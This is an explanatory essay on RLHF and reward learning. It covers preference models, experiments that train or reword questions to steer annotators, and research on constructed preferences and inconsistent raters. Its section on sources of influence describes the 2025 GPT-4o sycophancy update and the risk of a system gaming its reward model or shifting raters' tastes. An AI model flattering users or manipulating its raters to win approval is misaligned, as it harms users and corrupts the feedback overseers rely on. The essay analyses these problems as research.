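# Influencing Human Preferences to Steer Reward Learning: Methods, Ethics and Manipulation

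## How machines learn from human judgements, and where influence can enter

Reward learning means estimating what people want from their behaviour or judgements, so that designers can train an AI system to pursue the estimate. This estimate is a reward function, a rule that gives higher scores to better outcomes or actions. In the best-known version, people compare two outputs, usually chatbot answers to the same request, and pick the better one. An instruction sheet, a reworded question or new information can change these judgements, and so can anything that alters what the person cares about. Some researchers now influence the judgements deliberately. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people and redesigned interfaces so that the answers would better fit the assumptions behind the learning algorithm.

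For some tasks, a designer can write the reward function, so it doesn't have to be learned. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for example, describe a driving game whose complete reward function is minus 1 for every move, plus 1 for a coin and plus 50 for reaching the goal. By contrast, Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a blunt reply and a warm reply to someone who has a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. Most readers will know at once which they think is better, but hardly any could write a formula that gives the same answer here and the right answer for the next million requests.

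People find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*. In reward learning, designers therefore collect people's judgements and let the machine learn a formula for what counts as good. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the optimisation methods to control engineering, where success has a clear measure, such as the energy a physical system consumes. Developers kept these methods when they moved to language, where success is much harder to define.

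### From a comparison to a trained system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard form of reward learning for language models. It starts with a model that can already follow instructions. People compare the model's responses, and developers use a preference model, which relates people's choices to underlying rewards, to fit a reward model to those comparisons. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

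The comparison comes from an annotator, a person whose judgements become training data. The annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out a tie. Training usually keeps only which answer the annotator preferred, not by how much. When several annotators judge the same output, the designers combine their judgements, for instance by majority rule, as Coyne (2026) explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

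A verdict like this ranks two answers, whereas training needs a number for each. To get from one to the other, designers adopt a preference model: an assumption about how a person's reward function produces the answers they give. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which in its logistic form reads:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the gap is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, the formula predicts that A wins 73 times in 100. A gap of 3 raises this to 95, and a gap of zero gives an even split. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether both answers were good or both were bad.

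Fitting runs the formula backwards. If 73 people in 100 picked A, the gap that makes their choices most probable is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1. A real dataset spreads its judgements over a great many different pairs, so developers fine-tune a language model to produce a score for any text at all. For each recorded comparison the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the current scores gave to the annotator's actual choice. With a gap of 1 in the right direction the penalty is 0.31; with the same gap in the wrong direction it is 1.31. The product of this fitting is the reward model. (The names are confusingly close. The preference model is an assumption that designers make beforehand, and the reward model is what they get out.)

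In the last stage, the system writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them in place of the annotators, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model is at best a proxy for what the annotators wanted, optimising hard against it can raise the score while the answers get worse. Lambert treats some limit on how far the system drifts from its starting point as a necessary part of the method.

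Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues state that the person's reward function, r, is hidden, that the algorithm has only the person's choices, and that the fitting problem is undefined until someone specifies a preference model. Fitting the same choices with a different preference model gives a different reward function. The right model for tasks with many steps is disputed, since people might judge a clip by its total reward or by the quality of the decisions in it. An experimenter can avoid the problem by assigning the points, as in the driving game, and then checking whether the algorithm recovers them. With a chatbot there are no assigned points. The learned reward function is supposed to be judged against the person's own, which can be accessed only through their answers.

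Learning from human judgements relies heavily on assumptions. Lambert and colleagues list several, including that human preferences exist and that all of them can be quantified and measured. Reinforcement learning also assumes a stable reward, where the same action in the same state earns the same score, but they observe that human preferences "constantly drift". They prefer to think of a reward model as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate picture of anyone's values.

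### How much current systems depend on human comparisons

Developers rely on human preferences less than they did in 2023, but they still use them. Lambert now describes RLHF as one piece of post-training, the set of methods that turn a raw language model into a usable one. Another piece is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, which doesn't require annotators' preferences. AI judges also now do much of the comparing. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars a prompt, while a judgement from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but more bias, meaning that its errors lean the same way.

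Written principles usually guide the AI judges. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced, a language model reads a principle and two answers and picks the answer that fits the principle better. RLHF then uses those picks in place of human ones. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it called the document "the final authority" on how Claude should behave and said that Claude itself uses the text to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI says in a comparable document, the *Model Spec* (2025), that it trains its models to align to the principles there. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

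Developers still use human comparisons as well. Anthropic lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' jobs in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, mentions preference data for reinforcement learning and chats that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

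Written principles also depend on human judgement, because people write and revise them. OpenAI has changed the Model Spec as it learned more about users' preferences and heard from the public, so anything that influences those preferences can also influence the document, though more slowly.

### Four ways to change an answer

An annotator compares two answers to a question about back pain, one long, confident and reassuring, the other short and openly uncertain. She prefers the long one, but later she or another annotator prefers the short one. At least four different things could explain the change.

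| What changed | Example |
|---|---|
| How she turns her values into an answer | The question used to be "Which do you like more?" and is now "Which would you act on?" |
| What she believes | She finds out that the confident answer cites a trial that never took place. |
| What she values | Over months of this work she comes to care more about candour than about comfort. |
| Who answers | The company gives her place to a physiotherapist, who likes the short answer better. |

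These changes look the same in the dataset. A label that favoured the long answer now favours the short one, and the formula has no term for the reason. Suppose 73 of 100 annotators prefer the short answer before some change and 88 do afterwards. The fitted gap goes from about 1 to about 2, whether the company corrected a false belief, rewrote a question, altered what people care about or replaced a fifth of the workforce. The fitted gap also doesn't show how preferences vary among annotators. A hundred people with the same mild leaning towards the short answer can produce a 73–27 split, and so can 73 firm supporters and 27 firm opponents. In the second case, no individual annotator has a gap of 1, and the designers can shift the fitted gap just by recruiting a different mix of people.

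The causes still matter because they affect the supposed ground truth differently. Telling the annotator about the invented trial doesn't change her values, and presumably brings her answer closer to them. Rewording the question doesn't change her values either, but it may move her answer closer to them or further away. If her values change, what the designers set out to measure has changed, and a reward model that was perfectly accurate last year is now wrong about her. Replacing her with another annotator changes whose values the designers are measuring.

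Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues place their work in the first row of the table. They say they do not try to alter a person's reward function, only how the person uses it to generate a preference. This distinction is harder to maintain in practice, because an instruction such as "prefer the honest answer" could remind one annotator of something she already values, teach a second what the company means by honesty, and over time persuade a third to value honesty more. Separating the rows also assumes that annotators have settled values before anyone asks, and some psychologists think that people often form a preference while answering.

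Annotators sometimes change how they turn their judgements into answers without being prompted to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their responses would shape a learning system overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have. The expressed preference, or the answer a person gives, then reflects what they want the system to learn as much as what they think of the output.

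### Designers and learning systems as sources of influence

The designers of a training pipeline influence the judgements they collect, whether they mean to or not, because they have to elicit each one somehow, through questions, an interface, instructions, training and pay. Coyne lists decisions that someone has to make, including which annotators qualify, how the instructions should read, and whether to remove an annotator who gives too many unexpected responses. He also points to a considerable literature in which tiny differences in wording substantially change what respondents say.

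Commercial data collection leaves plenty of room for such effects. According to Lambert, the buyer and the data company first agree on detailed instructions covering corner cases and priorities. A typical contract then runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The first weeks include further calibration, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. Much of this is ordinary quality control, without which the buyer would get careless data, but it also changes annotators' answers until the buyer finds them useful. Lambert adds that researchers have hardly studied how subtle changes to an interface affect the people who use it.

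The other source of influence is the learning system. Training rewards it for outputs that people approve of, and one way to gain approval is to influence the people who give it. This can't happen during a single run against a fixed reward model, because no human reads the outputs. But developers often train in rounds and prefer comparisons between outputs of the current model or a closely related one, so the annotators for each new batch read what the last round of training produced. If those outputs make annotators more trusting or change their tastes, the next set of labels can reflect that. Feedback buttons in a public product shorten the loop, because the people who press them may talk to the system every day.

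One well-documented case shows how training on approval can go wrong, although it does not prove that a system changed anyone's values. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The company had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said the changes weakened its primary reward signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admitted that the new version was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions in an effort to please. The company began to withdraw the update three days after release. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

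Some testers had noticed before the launch that the model seemed slightly "off". The company launched it anyway because users had rated it positively in side-by-side trials, according to DeepLearning.AI's account, *The User Is Always… a Genius!* The developer later concluded that this approval had misled it. Flattery can win approval by appealing to tastes people already have, so the events in these accounts can be explained without assuming that users' tastes changed. A system that talks to the same people for years has more opportunity to change their tastes.

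Influence from either source creates the same difficulty for anyone who treats human feedback as the standard. If a developer reports that annotators now prefer its system in 88 comparisons out of 100, up from 73, the system may have improved, or the annotators may have moved towards it through training, recruitment, or months of reading its prose. The percentage alone doesn't show which happened. Agreement is evidence of quality to the extent that the same judges would have withheld it from a worse system. Teaching annotators to check citations makes them harder to fool, while dropping those who keep objecting raises agreement but leaves a panel more likely to approve of a worse system.

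## Changing how people answer while their values stay fixed

A learning algorithm can draw the wrong lesson from an annotator's choice if it makes a wrong assumption about why she made it. For example, she might pick one clip of a delivery van over another because the driver chose a sensible route, while the algorithm assumes that people pick whichever van earned more. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) tried to reduce this mismatch by changing how people answer.

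The researchers used the driving game, whose reward function they had set themselves. Participants learned the rewards by steering a delivery van around a grid, where hitting a sheep ended the trip with a loss of 50. They then watched pairs of clips, mostly three moves long, and chose one from each pair. The algorithm had to infer the reward function from these choices.

### Three ways to judge a clip

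Most work on RLHF assumes that people judge a clip by what happens in it. On this view they compare the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards inside each clip:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people go by regret, a measure of how far the driving fell short of perfect driving. Write V\*(s) for the total that a perfect driver could expect to earn from position s onwards. Write Q\*(s, a) for the total that a driver could expect after making move a at s and driving perfectly from then on. Each move's regret is the difference, and a clip's regret adds them up:

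regret = sum over all moves of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

A clip of perfect driving has a regret of zero, and every mistake raises it. The change in expected return instead compares the driver's prospects before and after the clip, counting what the driver earned on the way:

change in expected return = (partial return + V\*(end)) − V\*(start)

Any of these can go into the logistic formula from the Bradley–Terry model in place of the two rewards. With regret the order flips, because less is better:

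P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A))))

Suppose each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, reaching the goal adds 50, and the van starts five moves from the goal. The best possible total is 45. In clip A, the van makes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin on the third, so its partial return is −3 + 1 = −2. It is now eight moves from the goal and can add at most 42 more points, for a total of 40, so its regret is 5. In clip B, the van makes three moves towards the goal, so its partial return is −3. It can still add 48 points and finish with 45, so its regret is 0.

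The partial return model gives A a probability of about 0.73. The regret model gives A less than 0.01. (The change in expected return is −5 for A and 0 for B, so it yields the same prediction as regret, as it always does when moves have certain outcomes.)

Now suppose a person picks B, as most people probably would, and the algorithm assumes partial return. Both clips contain three moves, so the only difference in their contents is the coin. If this pair is the only data, the explanation that fits best is that coins are bad.

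Regret and the change in expected return can rank choices differently when outcomes depend on chance. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe road with a reward of 0 and a risky road that wins a prize half the time and loses 10 otherwise. With a prize of 9, the risky road loses 0.5 on average, so taking it has a regret of 0.5 whether the driver wins or loses. The change in expected return is +9 for a driver who wins, so by that measure winning on the risky road ranks above taking the safe one. With a prize of 11, the risky road becomes the right decision, and the safe road ranks last by regret. The ranking by change in expected return is the same for both prizes, with winning first, then the safe road, then losing.

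A person who always picks the better outcome would therefore give the same answers with either prize, and no number of those answers could show whether the van should gamble. Knox and colleagues used this case to prove that partial return can fail to identify the reward function. They also proved that answers based on regret, given unlimited comparisons of every possible pair, always identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. With partial return, some inconsistency in the answers helps, because how often people prefer one outcome to another indicates the size of the difference.

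### What the experiments did and found

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran three experiments and two follow-ups. Each had a control group and two groups that they tried to move towards different preference models. They checked whether the answers moved, and then whether a reward function learned from those answers made the van drive better under the true prices. On their scale, random driving scores 0, perfect driving scores 1, and anything above 0.9 counts as near-optimal. They trained on many batches of answers and counted how often the result was near-optimal. They compared the groups by eye, without a significance test.

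In the table, agreement is the share of answers that match the target rule applied without error.

| Experiment | Target | People, influenced / control | Agreement, control → influenced | Learned reward function, against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed statistics | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Better |
| Displayed statistics | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Worse |
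| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new domain | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new domain | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better |
| Reworded question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Better |
| Reworded question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |
| Reworded question, chance events | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | Better |
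| Reworded question, chance events | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | Mixed |

In the experiment with displayed statistics, one group saw each clip's score while choosing. Another saw its "opportunity cost", a plain-language term for regret, along with the figures behind it. The control group saw only the clips. All three groups answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" The first two used the numbers, though nobody told them to. The researchers call this a proof of concept, because a designer who could compute these numbers would already have the reward function and wouldn't need to ask people for their preferences.

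The training experiment is closer to something a company could do. Some participants learned to calculate partial return, which was called the "score so far". Others learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which decides regret when two clips start in the same place. Participants first labelled six practice pairs without guidance. The researchers then told them the rule and walked them through an example, and they labelled six more pairs with feedback on whether each answer was correct. After a warning about how not to choose, they labelled another six. Finally, each person labelled 50 pairs from a map not used in practice.

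Both groups moved clearly towards their targets, but the researchers had also changed the final question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while people trained on partial return were asked "which path has the highest score so far?" The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the lesson from that of the question, and the trained participants were arguably reporting a quantity rather than a preference.

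Training people on partial return also made the learned reward functions worse, even though the answers fitted the algorithm's assumption much better. The likely reason is a problem that Knox and colleagues had identified in 2022: comparisons between clips of equal length cannot show whether a constant has been added to the reward for every move. Adding 2 per move in the earlier example raises clip A's partial return from −2 to 4 and clip B's from −3 to 3. The gap is still 1 and the predicted answer is still 73%, but each move now earns a point, so the best plan is to drive around for ever. Comparisons in which one van finishes early can rule this out, because the extra 2 then counts a different number of times in each clip.

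Only 72 of the 500 pairs in the training experiment had one van reaching the goal early. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 more such pairs, learning with partial return improved for every group. They labeled the added pairs themselves using the true prices, so the result supports their diagnosis but does not show that human answers would have fixed the problem.

In the follow-up, the researchers taught people in the delivery game and then tested them in a space game with different penalties, which were 5 for a move, 15 for an asteroid field and 100 for a crash. People trained on partial return still applied that rule in the new game, but people trained on regret agreed with regret no more than the control group did. The researchers suspect fatigue. On seven-point scales, people taught regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, against 1.2 for those taught partial return,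 and their own skill at working out the quantity at 4.6, against 6.0. But 2.4 is still near the "very easy" end, so I doubt fatigue is the whole explanation. The control group already agreed with regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

The reward functions learned from the regret group's answers were still better than those learned from the control group's, which is odd if the improvement comes from answers conforming to the algorithm's assumption.

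The third experiment changed only the question. The researchers proposed candidate wordings and chose between them by a ranked vote. The control group again answered "Which path do you prefer?" To move people towards partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To move them towards regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The wording about outcomes produced a modest but statistically significant shift. The wording about decisions had no detectable effect, and agreement with regret fell by about a point.

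In the last follow-up, the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random. Entering one is a good idea far from the goal and a bad idea close to it. They kept the question about decision-making to steer people towards regret, and asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer them towards the change in expected return. Neither question moved people significantly towards its target, and the question about which path to start with significantly improved the fit to regret instead. A designer who used that question and fitted the answers to the change in expected return would have misread people's preferences.

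These studies are small, and their significance tests somewhat overstate the sample size by treating each label as a separate observation, although ten people supplied nearly 500 of them. The researchers also discarded participants who failed a comprehension survey or who ever preferred a clip that ended in disaster to one that didn't. In the training experiment, this removed 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial return group and 1 of 11 from the regret group. In the experiment with reworded questions, it removed 33 of 60. Participants took the survey after labelling, so the training may have affected who passed, and the remaining groups may differ in more than their training. The large shifts towards partial return are probably real despite these problems, but the small effects of wording are much less certain.

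### Does a shared convention leave the annotator with no complaint?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present their method as a way to get better data, but it could also support an argument that such influence is legitimate. The method leaves the annotator's values unchanged. How she turns those values into answers is partly a matter of convention, and someone has to choose the convention, much as a school has to decide whether marks reflect effort or results. Once she and the algorithm share a convention, the algorithm recovers her values more accurately, so she is better represented and has no grounds for complaint.

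The experiments could hardly have shown that values changed, because participants were told to judge by a price list instead of their own values, and no one measured what they cared about before or after. The researchers did rule out the possibility that training only taught people the prices better. If it had, a trained group's answers should have fitted every preference model better, but each group's answers best fitted the preference model it was trained towards. These results are evidence about what people understood. Giving feedback may still change the values of an annotator who spends months applying a company's rule to questions she cares about, but the experiments didn't test this.

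The researchers could have checked this fairly simply by bringing people back a week later and asking them the neutral question. If the old answers returned, the training had probably changed only the convention. If they didn't, it had changed something more lasting, though that might have been a habit rather than a value.

The claim about convention is partly right. "Which path do you prefer?" doesn't specify whether to judge the luck or the decision. In 2022, Knox and colleagues suspected that people can answer either way and that training or an interface could influence which they choose. Someone can say that winning a lottery is better than losing, and also that buying the ticket was a mistake, without changing her mind. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of answer, since together they contain more information than either alone.

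But people do not treat the choice as arbitrary. In every control group whose answers were compared with both models, the answers agreed more with regret than with partial return. After the training experiment, participants rated how often they had agreed with the rule on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. People followed the partial return rule even though they often thought it picked the wrong clip.

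Knox and colleagues describe two clips of driving. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, a car escapes the wall with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second car's reward, so the doomed car has the higher partial return, and an annotator who follows the rule will mark its clip as better. This is harmless if she knows that "better" now means "more reward so far" and the algorithm uses the same definition. However, the researchers had told participants that "the better path is always the one with the higher SCORE SO FAR". This is a claim about which driving is better, and a participant could reasonably think it false. Asking participants to report which clip had the higher score, whatever they thought of the driving, would have fitted the argument from convention better.

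People's answers depend on their beliefs as well as their values and the conventions they follow. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) proposes that annotators' preferences are shaped partly by what they think the system in training can do. An annotator who expects the van to blunder in narrow streets might prefer a longer road, even though a perfect driver would lose money by taking it. Her answer depends on a prediction that may be wrong, so designers who want to change it should presumably give her evidence about how the van drives. A new rule for answering would only hide the disagreement.

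The claim that a shared convention improves accuracy has the most evidence behind it, but that evidence is mixed. Displaying the statistics raised both conformity and the quality of the learned reward functions. Training people on partial return raised conformity but lowered quality. Training them on regret left conformity unchanged in the new game, but quality rose. So conformity seems to help when the chosen preference model can identify the reward function from the available clips, but other factors also matter.

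A mismatch can also do less damage than one would expect. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the case where people answer by regret but the algorithm assumes they answer by partial return. The algorithm then learns an approximation of each move's regret with the sign reversed, and treats it as reward. If the approximation were perfect, the best move in every position would score 0 and every other move would score less, so the van would still drive perfectly.

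If errors give some loop of moves a positive total score, the van can repeat that loop forever and never finish. If they give every loop a negative total, the van will head for an ending, even in a game where it would do better to keep going. Using the scores directly and using them as rewards led to different performance in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and this account predicted which would do better in 73 of those. The result may also explain why, in the training experiment, an algorithm that assumed partial return learned good reward functions from people trained on regret.

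Hong (2023), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that a small, adversarially chosen bias in human behaviour can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under assumptions that Hong considers reasonable, however, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the human. A designer who wants to justify training annotators on grounds of accuracy therefore has to show that the training makes the inferred reward more accurate for the task at hand, because answers that fit the model better don't establish this by themselves.

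The designer could also leave the annotators alone and change the algorithm's model of them. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) did this for language models in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. They multiply the gap between two rewards by a number, β, that represents how reliable an answer is. With a gap of 1, the model gives the annotator a 73% chance of picking the higher-reward option if β is 1, but only 55% if β is 0.2, so an answer with a low β has little effect on what the algorithm learns. An AI judge estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias lies behind the annotator's choice, and the formula β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))) turns a high D into a low β. The constant θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises.

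Horter and colleagues tested this on questions with known right answers, such as whether a woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They simulated biased annotators by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. The corrected language model chose unbiased answers more often than an uncorrected one and did no worse on unrelated tasks. This method doesn't require annotators to learn a rule or work through practice pairs. However, the AI judge now decides which of an annotator's answers to discount, and the annotator may never find out. Where there is no known right answer, it could discount an unusual value as though it were a mistake.

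Training at least lets the annotator see the rule and object to it, but it takes more of her time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people without the lessons finished in about half the time, and therefore paid them $3.75 instead of $7.50. Rewording a question without explaining why raises a separate ethical issue, because an annotator could object to covert influence even if it left her values alone and improved the data.

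### What would carry over to chatbot answers

The displayed statistics could not be used for conversations, because nobody has the true reward function for a conversation. A company could instead show annotators the current reward model's score for each answer. But if the annotators followed the scores as readily as the participants followed the numbers in the game, their choices would just repeat the reward model's guesses.

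Training could carry over only in part to annotating AI answers. In the delivery game, the price list and the rule determined the correct answer to each practice pair. No such standard determines whether a gentle answer is better than a blunt one, so someone at the company has to write the answer key, which will reflect that person's view of what a good answer is. Feedback on practice pairs would then teach annotators both a convention for answering and a view about what is good, with no clear way to separate the two.

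Much of current practice already looks like this. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) observe in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that companies tell raters in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour, then filter out disagreements or collapse them into one verdict. In the delivery game experiments, which Booth also worked on, participants received their values first and a convention for expressing them afterwards. But in the practice that D'Alonzo and colleagues criticise, the instructions help decide which values enter the training data.

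Rewording the question is the easiest method to transfer, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest it for cases where partial return would be hard to explain, including language model outputs. They note that most RLHF for language models compares single replies, which largely removes the difference between the preference models. Knox and colleagues showed in 2023 that this happens because, when each side of a comparison is a single reply, an algorithm that assumes partial return and one that assumes regret run the same calculation on the same data. Both produce a score for each reply, which the designers can interpret as the reply's immediate reward or as its quality as a decision.

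For single replies, the wording of the question may matter a good deal even though the choice of preference model doesn't affect the calculation. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about back pain. One reply lists five sensible exercises, and the other asks whether the pain began after a fall. An annotator asked "Which reply is more useful as it stands?" would probably choose the exercises. Asked "Which reply is the better next step?", she might choose the question, though her values hadn't changed. The algorithm could fit either answer, but the first would train the chatbot to make each reply as useful as possible by itself, while the second would train it to give up some usefulness now for a better conversation later. None of these experiments tested this, and the weak results for reworded questions in the delivery game are a reason not to assume that one well-chosen sentence would be enough.

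Judging the next step also requires the annotator to know more. Knox and colleagues point out that the regret model assumes people can recognise the best course of action when they see it, which is less true where they lack expertise. In the delivery game she needs to see the way to the goal, while in the back pain example she needs to know what a good clinician would do with the reply and whether the chatbot can do it. If she doubts it can handle the follow-up, she may reasonably prefer the exercises after all.

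The largest difference is that participants in the delivery game had a definite reward function to express, because the researchers had just given them one and tested them on it. An annotator comparing two replies about back pain may have no such definite view of how much reassurance matters relative to candour. The title of *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a similar doubt about the whole method. If she works out her view while answering, the question helps determine what she ends up valuing in that case, as well as how she expresses it.

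## Whether human feedback records a value that was already there

Suppose an annotator compares two replies about back pain and picks the reassuring one. She may be reporting a preference she already had, perhaps inaccurately. Or she may have had no view on reassurance versus candour until she was asked, and then formed one from whatever came to mind, such as a relative's slipped disc, the reply's confident tone or its length. Psychologists call the second kind a constructed preference, because the person forms it while answering.

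The logistic formula can fit a rater's choices whether she already had a preference or formed one when asked. If she would pick the reassuring reply over the candid one 73 times in 100, she might have a settled preference and occasionally misread the replies, or she might have no settled preference and happen to think of candour the other 27 times. These explanations differ in what it means for a reward model to be wrong. If her preference was settled, designers can ask whether their question elicited it accurately. If she formed it when asked, a different question might have produced a different preference, and there was no earlier preference to check either answer against.

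### What surveys and choice experiments found

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of research into whether people hold the opinions they report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same survey questions at different times. On several political issues the correlation was so low that many people might as well have answered at random. Researchers call an answer a non-attitude when the person has no opinion but gives one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey substantially changes the pattern of answers. Annotators often lack that option, and some can't mark two responses as tied.

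In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described preference reversals, in which people chose option A over option B but rated B higher on a scale. This is a problem for reward learning because a company that collected comparisons from these people would assign A the higher reward, while a company that collected ratings from them would assign it to B.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made framing effects famous in 1981. In the standard example, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of the equivalent 10% mortality rate. Slovic argued in 1995 that people build a preference from the considerations that seem relevant at the time, rather than reporting one from a complete ranking they already hold.

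A constructed preference still contains information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if an annotator picks A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. The annotator may be weighing real considerations differently on different days. A non-attitude is an answer with no considerations behind it, so averaging more such answers doesn't help. If the answer varies with the wording or order of the options, the developer may end up training a system on those details.

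Opinions on public policy also differ from choices between two texts on a screen. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that many comparisons involve clear differences in quality, where people probably do have stable preferences. They expect more trouble with questions about harm, political neutrality or emotional support. In the delivery game, where participants had a price list, rewording the question barely changed their answers.

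### Testing annotators for consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four kinds. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100. In each example, one annotator scored the same exchange more than once.

| Kind of answer | Example | Share of 44 cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 57% | Exclude it or give it less weight |
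| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 32% | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that merely repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | 9% | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, not yet firm | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 2% | Use it for training |

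The researchers propose telling these apart by showing an annotator the same item again later, rewording it without changing its meaning, reversing the order of the options, and checking whether her answers to related items fit together. A genuine preference should produce mostly consistent answers. But the tests would miss one common problem. If one annotator always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "emotionally supportive", both will look consistent even though they are answering different questions.

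The researchers picked the 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among ordinary answers. The sorting also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a preference behind the scores. They classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, largely because they judged that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

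Their estimate of how often PRISM annotators contradict themselves also depends on which pairs they count. In the main analysis, 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges (20%) differed by 15 points or more. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold but a pool of nearly 44,000 pairs, the figure was 55%.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various requests to an AI are. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests they considered equivalent in meaning. In 71% of cases an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they were more than 30 apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version.

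A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some of those decisions are open to question. One request asked how a security researcher would look for an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them". The request treated as its equivalent left out that reassurance and asked for detailed steps, so a careful annotator could rate it as more harmful.

For the two security requests, 22% of annotators changed their ratings by more than 30 points, but the average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3 because the changes cancelled out. For the reactor requests, they didn't cancel out, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The average can therefore be stable even when individual ratings aren't, provided that they don't all shift in the same direction.

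### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency in judgements of harm tends in one direction. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided that variation by the variation in random selections of the same annotator's ratings. A ratio of 1 would mean that ratings within a theme were no more alike than ratings chosen at random. Most annotators averaged below 1, so their ratings had some structure by theme.

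The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half did. In their abstract, the researchers mistakenly describe this gap as the amount by which filtering shifts mean ratings. If both halves supplied equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points, half the gap.

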